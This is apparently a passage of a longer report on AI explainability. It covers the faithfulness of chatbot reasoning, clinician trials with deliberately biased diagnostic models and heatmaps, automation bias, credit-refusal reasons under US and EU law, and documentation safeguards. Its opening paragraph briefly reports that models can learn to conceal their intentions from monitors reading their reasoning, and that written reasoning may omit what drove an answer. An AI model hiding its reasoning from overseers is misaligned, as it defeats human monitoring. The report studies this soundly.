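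Another 2025 test, by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was more encouraging. It used hints that a model could follow only by working through several steps, and the written reasoning almost always showed the model using the hint. Written reasoning therefore seems more reliable when a model needs it to solve the problem than when a simple cue is enough to sway the answer. That finding becomes less reassuring as models learn to solve harder problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI researchers also reported in 2025 that models can learn to conceal their intentions from monitors that read their reasoning.

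All the models in these tests are now old, and none of the tests compared how faithful the reasoning was for different groups of people. Popoola and Sheppard list this among the field's urgent open problems. A chatbot's reasoning could vary with a person's race or sex even when its answers do not, and training a chatbot to be inoffensive could teach it to leave out accurate but sensitive reasons. Turpin and colleagues found early evidence of a related problem in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave models ambiguous stories about people from different social groups, and the models sometimes chose the answer that fitted a stereotype and justified it with other details from the story.

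## Doctors shown explanations from a biased model

An accurate explanation can still fail if the reader does not notice what is wrong. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make their models' logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) showed clinicians advice from deliberately biased models, along with images that revealed the bias, but the images made little difference.

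### The experiment

The clinicians had to work out why patients had acute respiratory failure, a dangerous breathing problem. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. A patient can have more than one of these, and each needs a different treatment.

The 457 participants were doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat such patients in hospitals across 13 US states. According to The Hospitalist, each participant read nine short case descriptions with the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. They judged the first two cases without help. For the next six they also saw a model's estimate of how likely each disease was, and for the last they saw advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 participants to see explanations with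 the model's predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

The model was biased in three of the six cases with AI advice. The trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists three biased models, and each participant saw only one of them. One always rated heart failure as likely in patients with a body mass index of 30 or more. Another always rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or older. The third rated COPD as likely whenever the researchers had applied a particular filter to the X-ray. Each model gave ordinary predictions for the other two diseases.

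The explanations were heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that most affected a prediction. In the University of Michigan's example of the standard model, the heatmap colours part of a pneumonia patient's lung. The biased pneumonia model was actually trained to predict age, and its heatmap coloured the collarbones, chest bones and vertebrae, because bone density is a clue to age. Co-author Michael Sjoding told Axios in *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) that the heatmap for the biased heart-failure model highlighted body fat.

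AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* gives the share of correct diagnoses in each condition.

| What clinicians saw | Correct diagnoses | Change from working alone (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 |
| Standard model with heatmap | 77.4% | +4.4 |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 |
| Biased model with heatmap | 63.9% | −9.1 |

For every 100 diagnoses, the biased models led to about 11 extra mistakes. The heatmaps prevented about two of them, and Healthcare Dive reports that this 2.3-point improvement was not statistically significant. If the heatmaps had warned doctors about the bias, they should have helped much more with the biased models than with the standard one, where they raised accuracy by 1.5 points.

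Without heatmaps, most of the lost accuracy came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients did not have, the mistake the biased models encouraged.

### Why the heatmaps did not help

Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered the flaws in the explanations obvious and had expected participants to notice them. But a doctor who sees, for example, a high pneumonia score for an 82-year-old woman, with her bones highlighted, has to know that the colours mark what drove the score, realise that bones are no evidence of pneumonia, conclude that the score is worthless, and then judge the case as if the score had never appeared. The study does not show which of these steps participants failed at. According to AuntMinnie, two-thirds of them did not know that AI could be systematically biased based on patients' demographics, so many may not have been looking for this kind of fault.

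The highlighted features may also have seemed medically relevant. Old age and obesity raise the risk of pneumonia and heart failure, so a doctor could take the heatmap as a sign that the model had picked up a real risk factor, even though having a risk factor doesn't mean that a patient has the disease.

A heatmap is even less useful when a faulty model highlights the right organ. If the lower left lung is highlighted, the model may have responded to a cloudy patch caused by infection, the edge of the heart, or a quirk of the scanner. The heatmap shows only the location. A doctor who sees a cloudy patch there will naturally assume that it led to the prediction, and may become more confident in the prediction even if the patch had nothing to do with it.

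### The case for testing instead of explaining

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam had already argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021) that current explanation methods were unlikely to make AI safer for decisions about individual patients. They thought hospitals should rely on validation, which means testing the AI thoroughly on new patients, including those at other hospitals.

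A doctor who is given an explanation of one prediction must still decide whether the prediction is right, which is the problem the doctor wanted help with. The explanation can also create false confidence. Babic and colleagues, quoted in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, use the term "ersatz understanding" for the mistaken impression of understanding a black box better after reading a rationale for its output.

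Validation can show how often the model is wrong and for whom, which is more useful to know. Suppose a hospital had tested the biased pneumonia model on 200 patients aged over 80, and 80 of the patients had pneumonia. The model would have rated pneumonia as likely in all 200 and been wrong about 120. Anyone comparing results by age would have found the fault before doctors saw any predictions. Jabbour also recommends careful validation to find biased behaviour before hospitals use a model.

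### The asthma rule

The best counterexample to this argument is a model that would have passed its tests. Researchers were developing ways to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist who worked on the project, explains in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the plan was to treat low-risk patients outside hospital. One method produced rules that people could read, and one of these rules predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

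Doctors know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the patients with asthma in the data did die less often, because they tended to get care quickly and receive aggressive treatment. If a hospital had used the rule to send them home, they would have lost the treatment that made them low-risk.

An ordinary test would not have revealed this. Suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die under intensive treatment, compared with 10% of other patients. A model that predicts these rates will be right on new records from the same hospital, because those patients received the same treatment. If the hospital then sends the asthma patients home and 15% of them die, the model's 5% prediction will be far too low. A trial of the model in use could expose the problem, but only by putting patients at risk.

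The researchers chose a simpler model because they considered the project's neural networks, though more accurate, too risky to use on patients. A neural network trained on the same records could have learned the asthma pattern and others like it, and no one would have been able to read those patterns in the network.

Later work reduced the accuracy lost by that choice. Weld and Bansal's *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) describes an additive model, the general type Amsterdam used, that shows the effect of each input on a graph. With a moderate number of meaningful inputs, such models can be about as accurate as neural networks. The asthma effect appears on its own graph, and the article suggests correcting it by adding an input that accounts for the better care and retraining the model.

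Another option is to edit the graph. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) shows how a user can remove the asthma effect, so that the model gives asthma patients an average risk. This is a cautious change, since their true risk without special care may be above average. The same model predicts a lower risk for people over 100, and doctors worry that acting on this would deprive frail patients of care. They can see the pattern in the graph, but they need further research to find out whether it is real.

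*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* discusses a model for predicting deaths in intensive care, in which a priest's visit was a strong predictor. Such a model could start making mistakes if visiting habits changed, even if patients' health did not.

The asthma case is a strong argument against relying on test results alone, but it does not support using heatmaps. There, experts inspected the whole model before anyone used it, and they could read the rule itself. Jabbour and colleagues' participants had to interpret a coloured image while diagnosing one patient. Ghassemi and colleagues criticised explanations for individual decisions, so even if they are right, there is still a good case for inspecting models during development.

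The asthma problem also began with how the task was framed. The model predicted who would die under the usual treatment, but the hospital needed to know who would be safe without it.

### Choosing what to show, and to whom

The instruction to "explain the model" is therefore too vague. A developer has to decide who will read the explanation, what that person can do about a fault, and whether to show a rule, a picture, an argument or nothing. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* suggests using explanations of the whole model to look for systematic bias, for example by checking whether age or race has an unusually large effect. Someone doing this check has time to investigate and can change the model.

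A heatmap may do little to help a doctor, even when the model is good. In an experiment described in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap, but the second increase was not statistically significant.

Developers can also hide predictions that are likely to be wrong, a method called selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 clinicians and the same three diseases. For some participants, the message "the model defers to you" replaced every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones because no real filter would be perfect. The table gives results for the predictions the filter picked out,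 with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | No AI | Wrong advice shown | Advice withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% (47–75) | 50% (36–65) | 55% (40–69) |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% (22–42) | 41% (31–53) | 42% (31–53) |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% (18–67) | 55% (28–79) | 41% (19–68) |

The intervals are wide and overlap, but the analysis accounted for differences between clinicians and between cases, and the drop from 62% to 50% was very unlikely to be due to chance. Withholding the bad advice brought unneeded treatments back to their normal level, but clinicians still failed to give 42% of the treatments patients needed, significantly more than when they worked without AI.

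The clinicians may have assumed that a patient did not have a disease if the model did not mention it, although they had all ticked a box confirming that an omission did not mean this. Missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used such tools before and by 13 points among the rest. This comparison was exploratory, and the experienced users were also more likely to be physicians.

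### From automation bias to language models

Researchers first described automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it, in aviation. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a medical example in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

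Unlike a heatmap, advice from a large language model includes fluent arguments and references that doctors can check, but it does not necessarily help them. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors scored a median of 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to a language model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access.

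The form of the advice may partly explain this. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups and gave each radiologist 20 cases. One group worked without AI. The other three saw GPT-4's advice as a single diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

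Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with no AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2). The single diagnosis raised it by 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) and the list by 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0), so neither had a clear benefit.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors catch the model's errors. When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists followed it 30% of the time if they saw the reasoning and at least 63% of the time if they saw the list. But radiologists who saw only a single diagnosis followed wrong advice just as rarely as the reasoning group, 25 to 31% of the time. The reasoning group also received slightly better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis. One analysis that adjusted for this still favoured the reasoning, but another, limited to cases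 where the advice was equally good in every format, showed no significant benefit.

Written reasoning could help a doctor even if it doesn't accurately describe how the model reached its answer. A radiologist can check whether the scan shows the described lesion and whether that lesion fits the diagnosis. Written reasoning is therefore more useful than a heatmap for judging the answer, though not for discovering a bias that the text leaves out.

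An AI system can also support its answers with references. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) introduces CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and textbooks. Forty-six physicians each answered 16 questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and judging whether each passage supported it. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

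The table shows what happened when the physician and CORA disagreed and one of them was right.

| | A citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| CORA was right, and the physician switched to its answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| CORA was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

A passage can discuss the right disease or drug without showing that the answer is correct, and physicians often failed to notice this. The last row is based on only 48 decisions, and the 35% has a confidence interval of 17 to 53%. The researchers also did not vary the citations, so they may not have caused all of the difference. A physician who was already unsure may have been more willing both to see support in a passage and to change the answer.

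The wider evidence is also mixed. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites recent meta-analyses in which clinicians using language models outperformed clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis, but the effects varied widely and the studies had a substantial risk of bias. It also cites a study in which models' explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though they contained a fair number of errors.

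### How far vignettes predict practice

Vignettes let researchers show many doctors the same wrong advice without harming anyone. They provide good evidence that doctors can be misled, reasonable evidence about which kinds of advice mislead them more, and much weaker evidence about how often this happens in hospitals. A doctor with a real patient can order another test, ask a colleague or wait to see whether a treatment works, and has more reason to be careful. But time pressure is likely to make errors from automation bias worse, according to an editorial, quoted by AuntMinnie, on Jabbour and colleagues' 2023 study.

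The error rate in the 2023 study was also artificial, because the predictions in half of the AI-assisted cases came from a biased model. Doctors who saw that many bad predictions at work might learn to distrust the tool, as they might distrust a sepsis alarm that is usually wrong. If errors were rare, doctors might stop checking for them.

More realistic studies have begun to appear. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested spoken consultations in which the AI made suggestions while the doctor was still gathering information, and also found a sign of over-reliance. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, compared the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who had not. A classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which suggests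 that doctors were not simply copying the chatbot. But similar notes do not show what doctors do when a chatbot is wrong, and researchers cannot ethically test this by planting wrong advice in a real patient's record.

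## Reasons given to people refused credit

Unlike a doctor, who can examine a patient again if they doubt a model's advice, someone refused a loan usually has only a letter from the lender. The few reasons in it may be all they ever learn about the decision. US law requires lenders to give reasons, but lenders have a lot of freedom in how they choose them.

### What the lender must tell the applicant

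The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bans discrimination in lending, and in 1976 Congress amended it to make lenders explain refusals. The details are in Regulation B, which a federal agency, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), oversees. According to *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, a lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses credit, it must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. The same duty applies when a lender closes someone's account or refuses to raise their credit limit.

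The lender must give the main reasons for the refusal, and these must accurately describe factors it considered. Writing that the applicant's score was too low is not enough. However, the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a letter can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the applicant had moved too recently. The regulation does not set a number of reasons, but according to the commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help.

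Lenders can copy the sample letters in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002*. One has a checklist of 23 standard reasons, such as "limited credit experience", and a space for other reasons.

A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, entitles the applicant to see any credit score the lender used, along with up to four or five factors that lowered it. These factors explain only the score, so they cannot replace the lender's reasons for its decision. For example, a lender might refuse a car loan because of the car's age, which has nothing to do with the applicant's credit history.

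### One refusal, two sets of reasons

Suppose Maya applies for a loan and scores 165 points when the lender requires 200. To decide which factors led to the refusal, the lender has to compare her with other applicants. The commentary accepts a comparison with the average for all applicants or for those who narrowly passed. The table shows both.

| Factor | Maya's points | Average, all applicants | Maya's shortfall | Average, just qualified | Maya's shortfall |
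|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 50 | 75 | 25 | 52 | 2 |
| Debts relative to income | 35 | 55 | 20 | 40 | 5 |
| Length of credit history | 25 | 35 | 10 | 43 | 18 |
| Time in current job | 20 | 25 | 5 | 32 | 12 |
| Recent credit applications | 35 | 35 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| Total | 165 | 225 | 60 | 202 | 37 |

Like Maya, people who just qualify with this lender tend to have poor payment records and large debts, but they make up for them with long credit histories and steady jobs. If the lender gives two reasons for refusing her and compares her with all applicants, her letter will list her payment record and debts. If it compares her with those who just qualified, the letter will list the length of her credit history and her time in her job. Both letters are accurate, and the model, her points and the refusal are the same in each case.

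A letter with four reasons would list the same four factors under either comparison, but in a different order. The choice of comparison therefore matters most when the lender gives few reasons or the model has many inputs. The commentary also allows any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either comparison, which is a loose standard when the two can disagree this much.

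The comparison with people who just qualified seems closer to what Maya wants to know, but it could easily mislead her. If she matched their average on both listed factors, she would gain 30 points but still fail with a score of 195. Matching the average applicant on payment record and debts would bring her to 210. Suppose paying off a credit card would raise her points for debts from 35 to 75, which alone would bring her to 205. One of the two letters does not mention debts, and the other does not give the amount she would need to repay.

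A points system makes these calculations easy because each factor has its own points. In a neural network, the effect of Maya's debts may depend on her income, her job and every other factor, so the lender needs a post-hoc method such as SHAP to divide the score among the factors. SHAP requires a comparison group too.

The lender must then turn the model's inputs into phrases, which can also change the ranking of reasons. If three inputs about debt each lower an applicant's score by 8 points and one about employment lowers it by 15, employment comes first when the lender ranks each input separately. If the lender adds up the three debt inputs, debt comes first with 24 points.

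### The CFPB's guidance on complex models

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) addresses lenders whose models are so complex that they cannot identify the reasons for a refusal. It concludes that the law prohibits lenders from using such a model if they cannot then give specific and accurate reasons. Lenders cannot use their failure to understand their own methods as a defence. In a footnote, the CFPB adds that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check how accurate the approximation is, which may be impossible for some models.

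The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) dealt with lenders that give reasons by ticking the nearest item on the standard checklist. If a model turned someone down because of their profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not meet the lender's obligations, even if the lender saw the profession as a sign of future earnings. If a lender cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to state the type of shop or goods. The Federal Trade Commission had already alleged in 2008 that CompuCredit limited customers' credit partly because they shopped at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

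The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on May 12, 2025. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal, the agency said it now wanted to issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It called the withdrawals "not necessarily final" and said it might reissue some of the guidance.

The duty to give reasons remains, because it comes from ECOA and Regulation B. The circulars were policy statements that imposed no legal requirements of their own, and much of their text was quoted from the regulation and its commentary. The rule against ticking the "closest identifiable factor", for example, is in the comments on the sample forms. Lenders no longer have the CFPB's explicit answer about black-box models or its examples about professions and shopping, but a court could reach the same conclusions from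 the regulation. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has published advice for lawyers on how to keep using the withdrawn documents in court.

Enforcement has probably changed more than the law. In the same notice, the CFPB said it was reducing its enforcement to what statutes require, and noted that states and other federal agencies share much of its authority.

### The 2026 changes to Regulation B

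The CFPB has since changed Regulation B twice, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002*, but none of the listed changes affects the duty to give applicants reasons. A rule of May 1, 2026 removed "denial-reason data", but this refers to information that lenders report to the government about small-business loans, not to the letters they send applicants.

A rule of April 22, 2026 matters more, because it limits what applicants can do with an accurate reason. It removed the "effects test", under which a lending practice could be unlawful if it harmed one group more than others without adequate justification, even if the lender had not meant to discriminate. Suppose a lender sends a woman a letter truthfully saying that it refused her credit because of her occupation, and most people in the occupations it marks down are women. Under the old regulation, she could have used the letter to start a discrimination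 claim, but now she would have to show that the lender intended to discriminate, which is much harder with the letter alone.

The change took effect on July 21, 2026. Consumer Finance Monitor, a legal blog, reports that the National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs have sued, arguing that the CFPB had no authority to remove the test, because ECOA itself allows such claims. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule while it considers the case, and both sides will file arguments until January 12, 2027.

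### What EU law requires

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet assessed her automatically. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that her credit score was good, so the refusal made little sense to her. She asked for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

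An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her this information or a sufficient reason for withholding it. Another court, which had to enforce that ruling, was unsure what the company should hand over, so it asked the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU).

The Court answered on February 27, 2025, in case C-203/22. According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a summary for the press, the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. The company must describe the "procedure and principles" it actually applied, so that the person can tell which of their personal data it used and how. In the CJEU's judgment, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court held that neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It suggested that a company might instead tell people to what extent different personal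 data would have led to a different result.

Maya would find that more useful than either of her letters, because the lender could tell her that she would have qualified with smaller debts. But the lender would still have to choose which change to describe, and Bordt and colleagues' work on German credit data suggests it would have many to choose from. It could tell Maya that she would qualify if she paid off her card, or if she stayed in her job for another six years, and both might be true.

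Dun & Bradstreet had objected that its method was a trade secret. MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025) reports that, under the Court's ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must take the matter to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the applicant's. The authority or court can examine the information without showing it to the applicant. Austrian law generally denied people access where it would endanger a business secret, and the Court ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exclusion.

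This procedure gives applicants an independent check that a refusal letter in the United States does not provide. But it is slow, and few people will go to court over a €10-a-month phone contract.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right. If an organisation uses the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision about someone, that person can ask it for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must believe that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act classes most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Unlike the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human took part, so it could help an applicant whose loan officer relied on a score. It applies only where other EU law does not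 already provide the same right.

Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 86 applies from August 2, 2026. In July 2026, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems of this kind to December 2, 2027. Those duties are in a different chapter, so delaying them does not automatically delay the right to an explanation. On that reading, applicants have had the right since August 2026. But a lender could argue that no system counts as high-risk until the postponed rules apply, so an applicant would be safer relying on the GDPR for now.

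### Testing the tools on lending models

All of these rules assume that a lender can find out why its model refused someone. FinRegLab, a non-profit research organisation, worked with two Stanford professors to test this assumption and published the results in 2022. An updated version appeared in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023).

The researchers built lending models ranging from simple to complex, then applied several free explanation tools and commercial ones from seven firms, including Zest AI and SolasAI. According to FinRegLab, they were partly testing whether different tools gave consistent answers to the same questions about the same models.

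In the study, some tools could reliably identify inputs that mattered to a model's predictions, but no tool was best at every task a regulator might set. Tools that automatically searched for less discriminatory versions of a model improved its results on fairness measures, according to *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, a shorter paper drawn from the same research. SolasAI, one of the companies in the study, is now among the plaintiffs trying to restore the effects test.

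Tools can agree and still be wrong, so a more direct test is to change the input that a tool gives as the reason and measure how much the score changes. A lender could still pass this test with a reason that doesn't help the applicant. Raising Maya's payment record to the average for all applicants would add 25 points to her score, more than any other factor in that comparison, but she would still be refused.

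The study's models were also built for research, so a lender that wants to rely on one of these tools would need to repeat the tests on its own model and applicants.

### Accurate reasons that do not help

Lenders can make a reasonable case for short, standard reasons. People are more likely to read four phrases than a page of statistics, and standard wording makes it easier to treat applicants alike and train staff. Lenders who use the sample forms properly also get legal protection. If a lender published the exact value of every answer, some applicants might change what they report without becoming more likely to repay, and competitors could copy the model. Precise advice can also go out of date. If the lender told Maya that paying off her card would be enough, and then raised its pass mark to 210, she would have repaid the debt and still be refused.

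Short reasons are also quite good at exposing mistakes. A woman who has never been bankrupt will know something is wrong if her letter lists bankruptcy, and she can ask the credit bureau to correct its records. She does not need to know how many points the bankruptcy took off her score to do this.

The reasons are much less useful to someone whose records are correct. One of the CFPB's sample letters lists "type of occupation" as a reason. This could be accurate, but a waiter could not tell from it whether the lender objects to restaurants, tips or irregular hours, and few people will change careers to get a loan. "Length of residence" may not make clear whether the applicant has lived somewhere too long or not long enough. In the 2023 circular, the CFPB argued that because lenders do not have to explain why a factor counts, it may be even more important that they state precisely which factor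 it was.

In November 2026, the campaign group Better Markets criticised AI guidance from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), the group said the guidance fails to address the risk of discrimination when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons.

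From January 1, 2027, banks in Colorado will have to tell customers when they use AI in decisions that affect them, show them all the data the AI used to deny a loan or a new account, and let them correct any errors, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). In Colorado, Maya could check whether the lender had the right figure for her debts, but the figure alone would not tell her how much she needed to pay off.

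## Safeguards proposed for each kind of decision

Most of the safeguards that researchers and regulators propose apply when a model's target, labels and explanations are being chosen, long before a lender, for example, sends out a refusal letter. These process safeguards require developers to carry out a review or test, or keep a written record, rather than change the algorithm. It is fairly easy to check whether a developer has done this, but much harder to tell whether anyone was better off as a result.

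### Choosing a target, or deciding not to build

The simplest safeguard for framing is for the team to write a one-page statement of the goal, the target variable and the alternatives it rejected before anyone trains a model. For the hospital programme, the statement would have listed medical spending as the target and perhaps the number of chronic conditions as a rejected alternative. A reviewer with no technical training could then have asked whether equally ill patients always cost the same to treat.

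The car-finance team could have rewritten such a page each time its target changed. That would at least have given staff a chance to notice what they were giving up.

A written statement does not show whether the target is a good one. To check, the team has to compare the target with another measure of the same thing, separately for each group, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with risk scores and illness. In *Domain Knowledge Elicitation for Data Curation to Promote Trustworthiness in Artificial Intelligence*, Clemens-Sewall, Rafkin and Cervantes list twelve questions that data scientists can ask experts in the field. One is whether any labels are imperfect proxies and, if so, how they systematically differ from what they stand for. Others cover why values are missing, whether a trained person could do the task using the same data, and whether the system will encounter cases unlike any in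 the data.

A doctor who was asked the proxy question about medical spending might well have mentioned patients who struggle to get to a clinic. But Clemens-Sewall and colleagues wrote the questions for teams that already have a labelled dataset, and choosing a new target at that stage may mean starting again.

Affected people can raise doubts that are not in any dataset, but this helps only if someone acts on them. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council about Smart Check, then went ahead even though the council had asked it to stop. A team that seriously considers not building a system would decide at the start what result would end the project and who could end it.

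### Keeping a record of the labelling

In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, a short definition worked no better than none, which is a good reason to write detailed labelling instructions. Publishing the instructions lets later labellers apply the same rules, as long as the original team wrote all of them down.

Developers can also keep each person's label instead of just the majority vote. Suppose 20 people label two comments, and 11 call the first hateful while all 20 call the second hateful. A majority vote gives both comments the same label, so people need the individual labels to find out later which decisions were close or whether the nine dissenters had something in common.

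Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), recommends asking labellers for their reasons too. For example, a labeller would write "this x-ray contains a tumour because…" instead of "this x-ray contains a tumour". When the system later finds a tumour in a new image, staff can help explain the result by looking up the reasons recorded for the most similar training images.

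This is a good way to check the labels, but using it to explain the model is risky. The labeller may have written about the shape of a shadow, while the model responded to a mark left by the scanner. The explanation would then sound like a radiologist's but have little to do with how the model produced its output.

The ICO also describes PROV, a standard vocabulary for recording where data came from, who handled it and what happened at each step. A lender could use it to trace a loan decision back to the original records and the staff responsible. According to the guidance, nobody had yet worked out how to use such records to explain the model itself.

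The last safeguard for labelling is to test the model on labels that people made for its intended use. A school might train a dress-code model on cheap factual labels, such as whether a skirt is short. If the school tests the model on more factual labels, it will not find out that staff would have excused many of the outfits the model flags. It could find this out by asking staff to judge a few hundred outfits under the actual code, even if it could not afford to relabel everything.

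### Trying out the explanations

For explanations, developers can report fidelity for each group and check whether the errors favour one group. They can also state the limits plainly, for example that a list of reasons is approximate, or that improving the listed factors may not be enough to get a loan.

Neither step shows whether users will understand an explanation, so developers also need to test it with them. The test should include cases where the model is wrong, because an explanation that makes people more confident in good advice may do the same for bad advice. Developers should not rely on their own opinion of how clear an explanation is, since Jabbour's team wrongly expected clinicians to see the flaws in its heatmaps.

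### A safeguard sheet for a hiring model

Suppose a company wants to hire call centre staff who solve callers' problems, and it wants a model to shortlist applicants. The data team suggests predicting the rating that managers give new staff after six months, since those ratings are already in the personnel files.

The company's safeguard sheet requires a second measure, so the team looks at how often callers have to ring back about the same problem. It checks 200 recent recruits, 100 on the day shift and 100 on the evening shift. By this measure, 60 people on each shift are good at the job. Managers, who mostly work days, gave good ratings to 54 of the 60 on the day shift but only 30 of the 60 on the evening shift, so the ratings miss 10% of the good day staff and 50% of the good evening staff. If many evening workers are students, a model trained on the ratings could learn to score students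 lower.

The table shows the rest of the sheet.

| Entry | What the company writes | What the check leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Manager's rating after six months | The team replaces it with reviewers' scores for recorded calls |
| Rejected alternatives | Calls per hour, which rewards rushing; staying a year, which depends on pay and shifts | A reviewer agrees with both rejections |
| Gaps in the data | No results for applicants the company turned down | The company hires 50 qualified applicants at random to see how they do |
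| Affected people | Current staff and recent applicants | Evening staff say they get harder calls, so reviewers compare calls of the same type |
| Labels | Two reviewers score each call using written rules; the company keeps both scores and the reasons | Reviewers disagree about calls they had to transfer, so the team clarifies the rule |
| Explanation | Recruiters see three reasons for each score | Fidelity is 92% for most applicants but 78% for people with a career break, so the team switches to a points system |
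| Reason to stop | The model does no better than a 20-minute practice call | In a trial, 66 of 100 recruits chosen by the model do well, against 67 of 100 chosen by practice call |

Under its own rule, the company should drop the model and use practice calls. But all the discoveries are in the last column. Someone could fill in the middle column in an afternoon without comparing anything. The sheet would then be complete, but the model would still mark students down.

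### Datasheets, model cards and responsible-use labels

Several standard documents address some of the same issues. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets for datasets in 2018, inspired by the sheets that come with electronic components. Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and others proposed model cards, a similar document for trained models. More recently, Marzyeh Ghassemi and Elaine Nsoesie proposed labels for medical AI modelled on those for prescription drugs, as Ghassemi explains in MIT News' *Should we label AI systems like we do prescription drugs?* In 2023, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the AI Risk Management Framework, a broader, voluntary guide for organisations.

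| Instrument | Subject | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | A dataset | Why and how people collected the data, what the data contain, cleaning and labelling, suitable uses, maintenance |
| Model card | A trained model | Intended uses, training and test data, results for different groups, ethical concerns, limitations |
| Responsible-use label | A model used in health care | Approved and unapproved uses, "ingredients", completed studies, possible side effects, warnings |
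| NIST framework | An organisation's management of AI risks | Who is responsible, the system's purpose and setting, test results, how to respond to each risk |

A team could keep its labelling records in a datasheet and its fidelity figures in a model card. Neither document has a standard section for targets that the team considered and rejected. The NIST framework comes closest to including an option not to build, because one of its steps is to decide whether to go ahead with developing or using a system.

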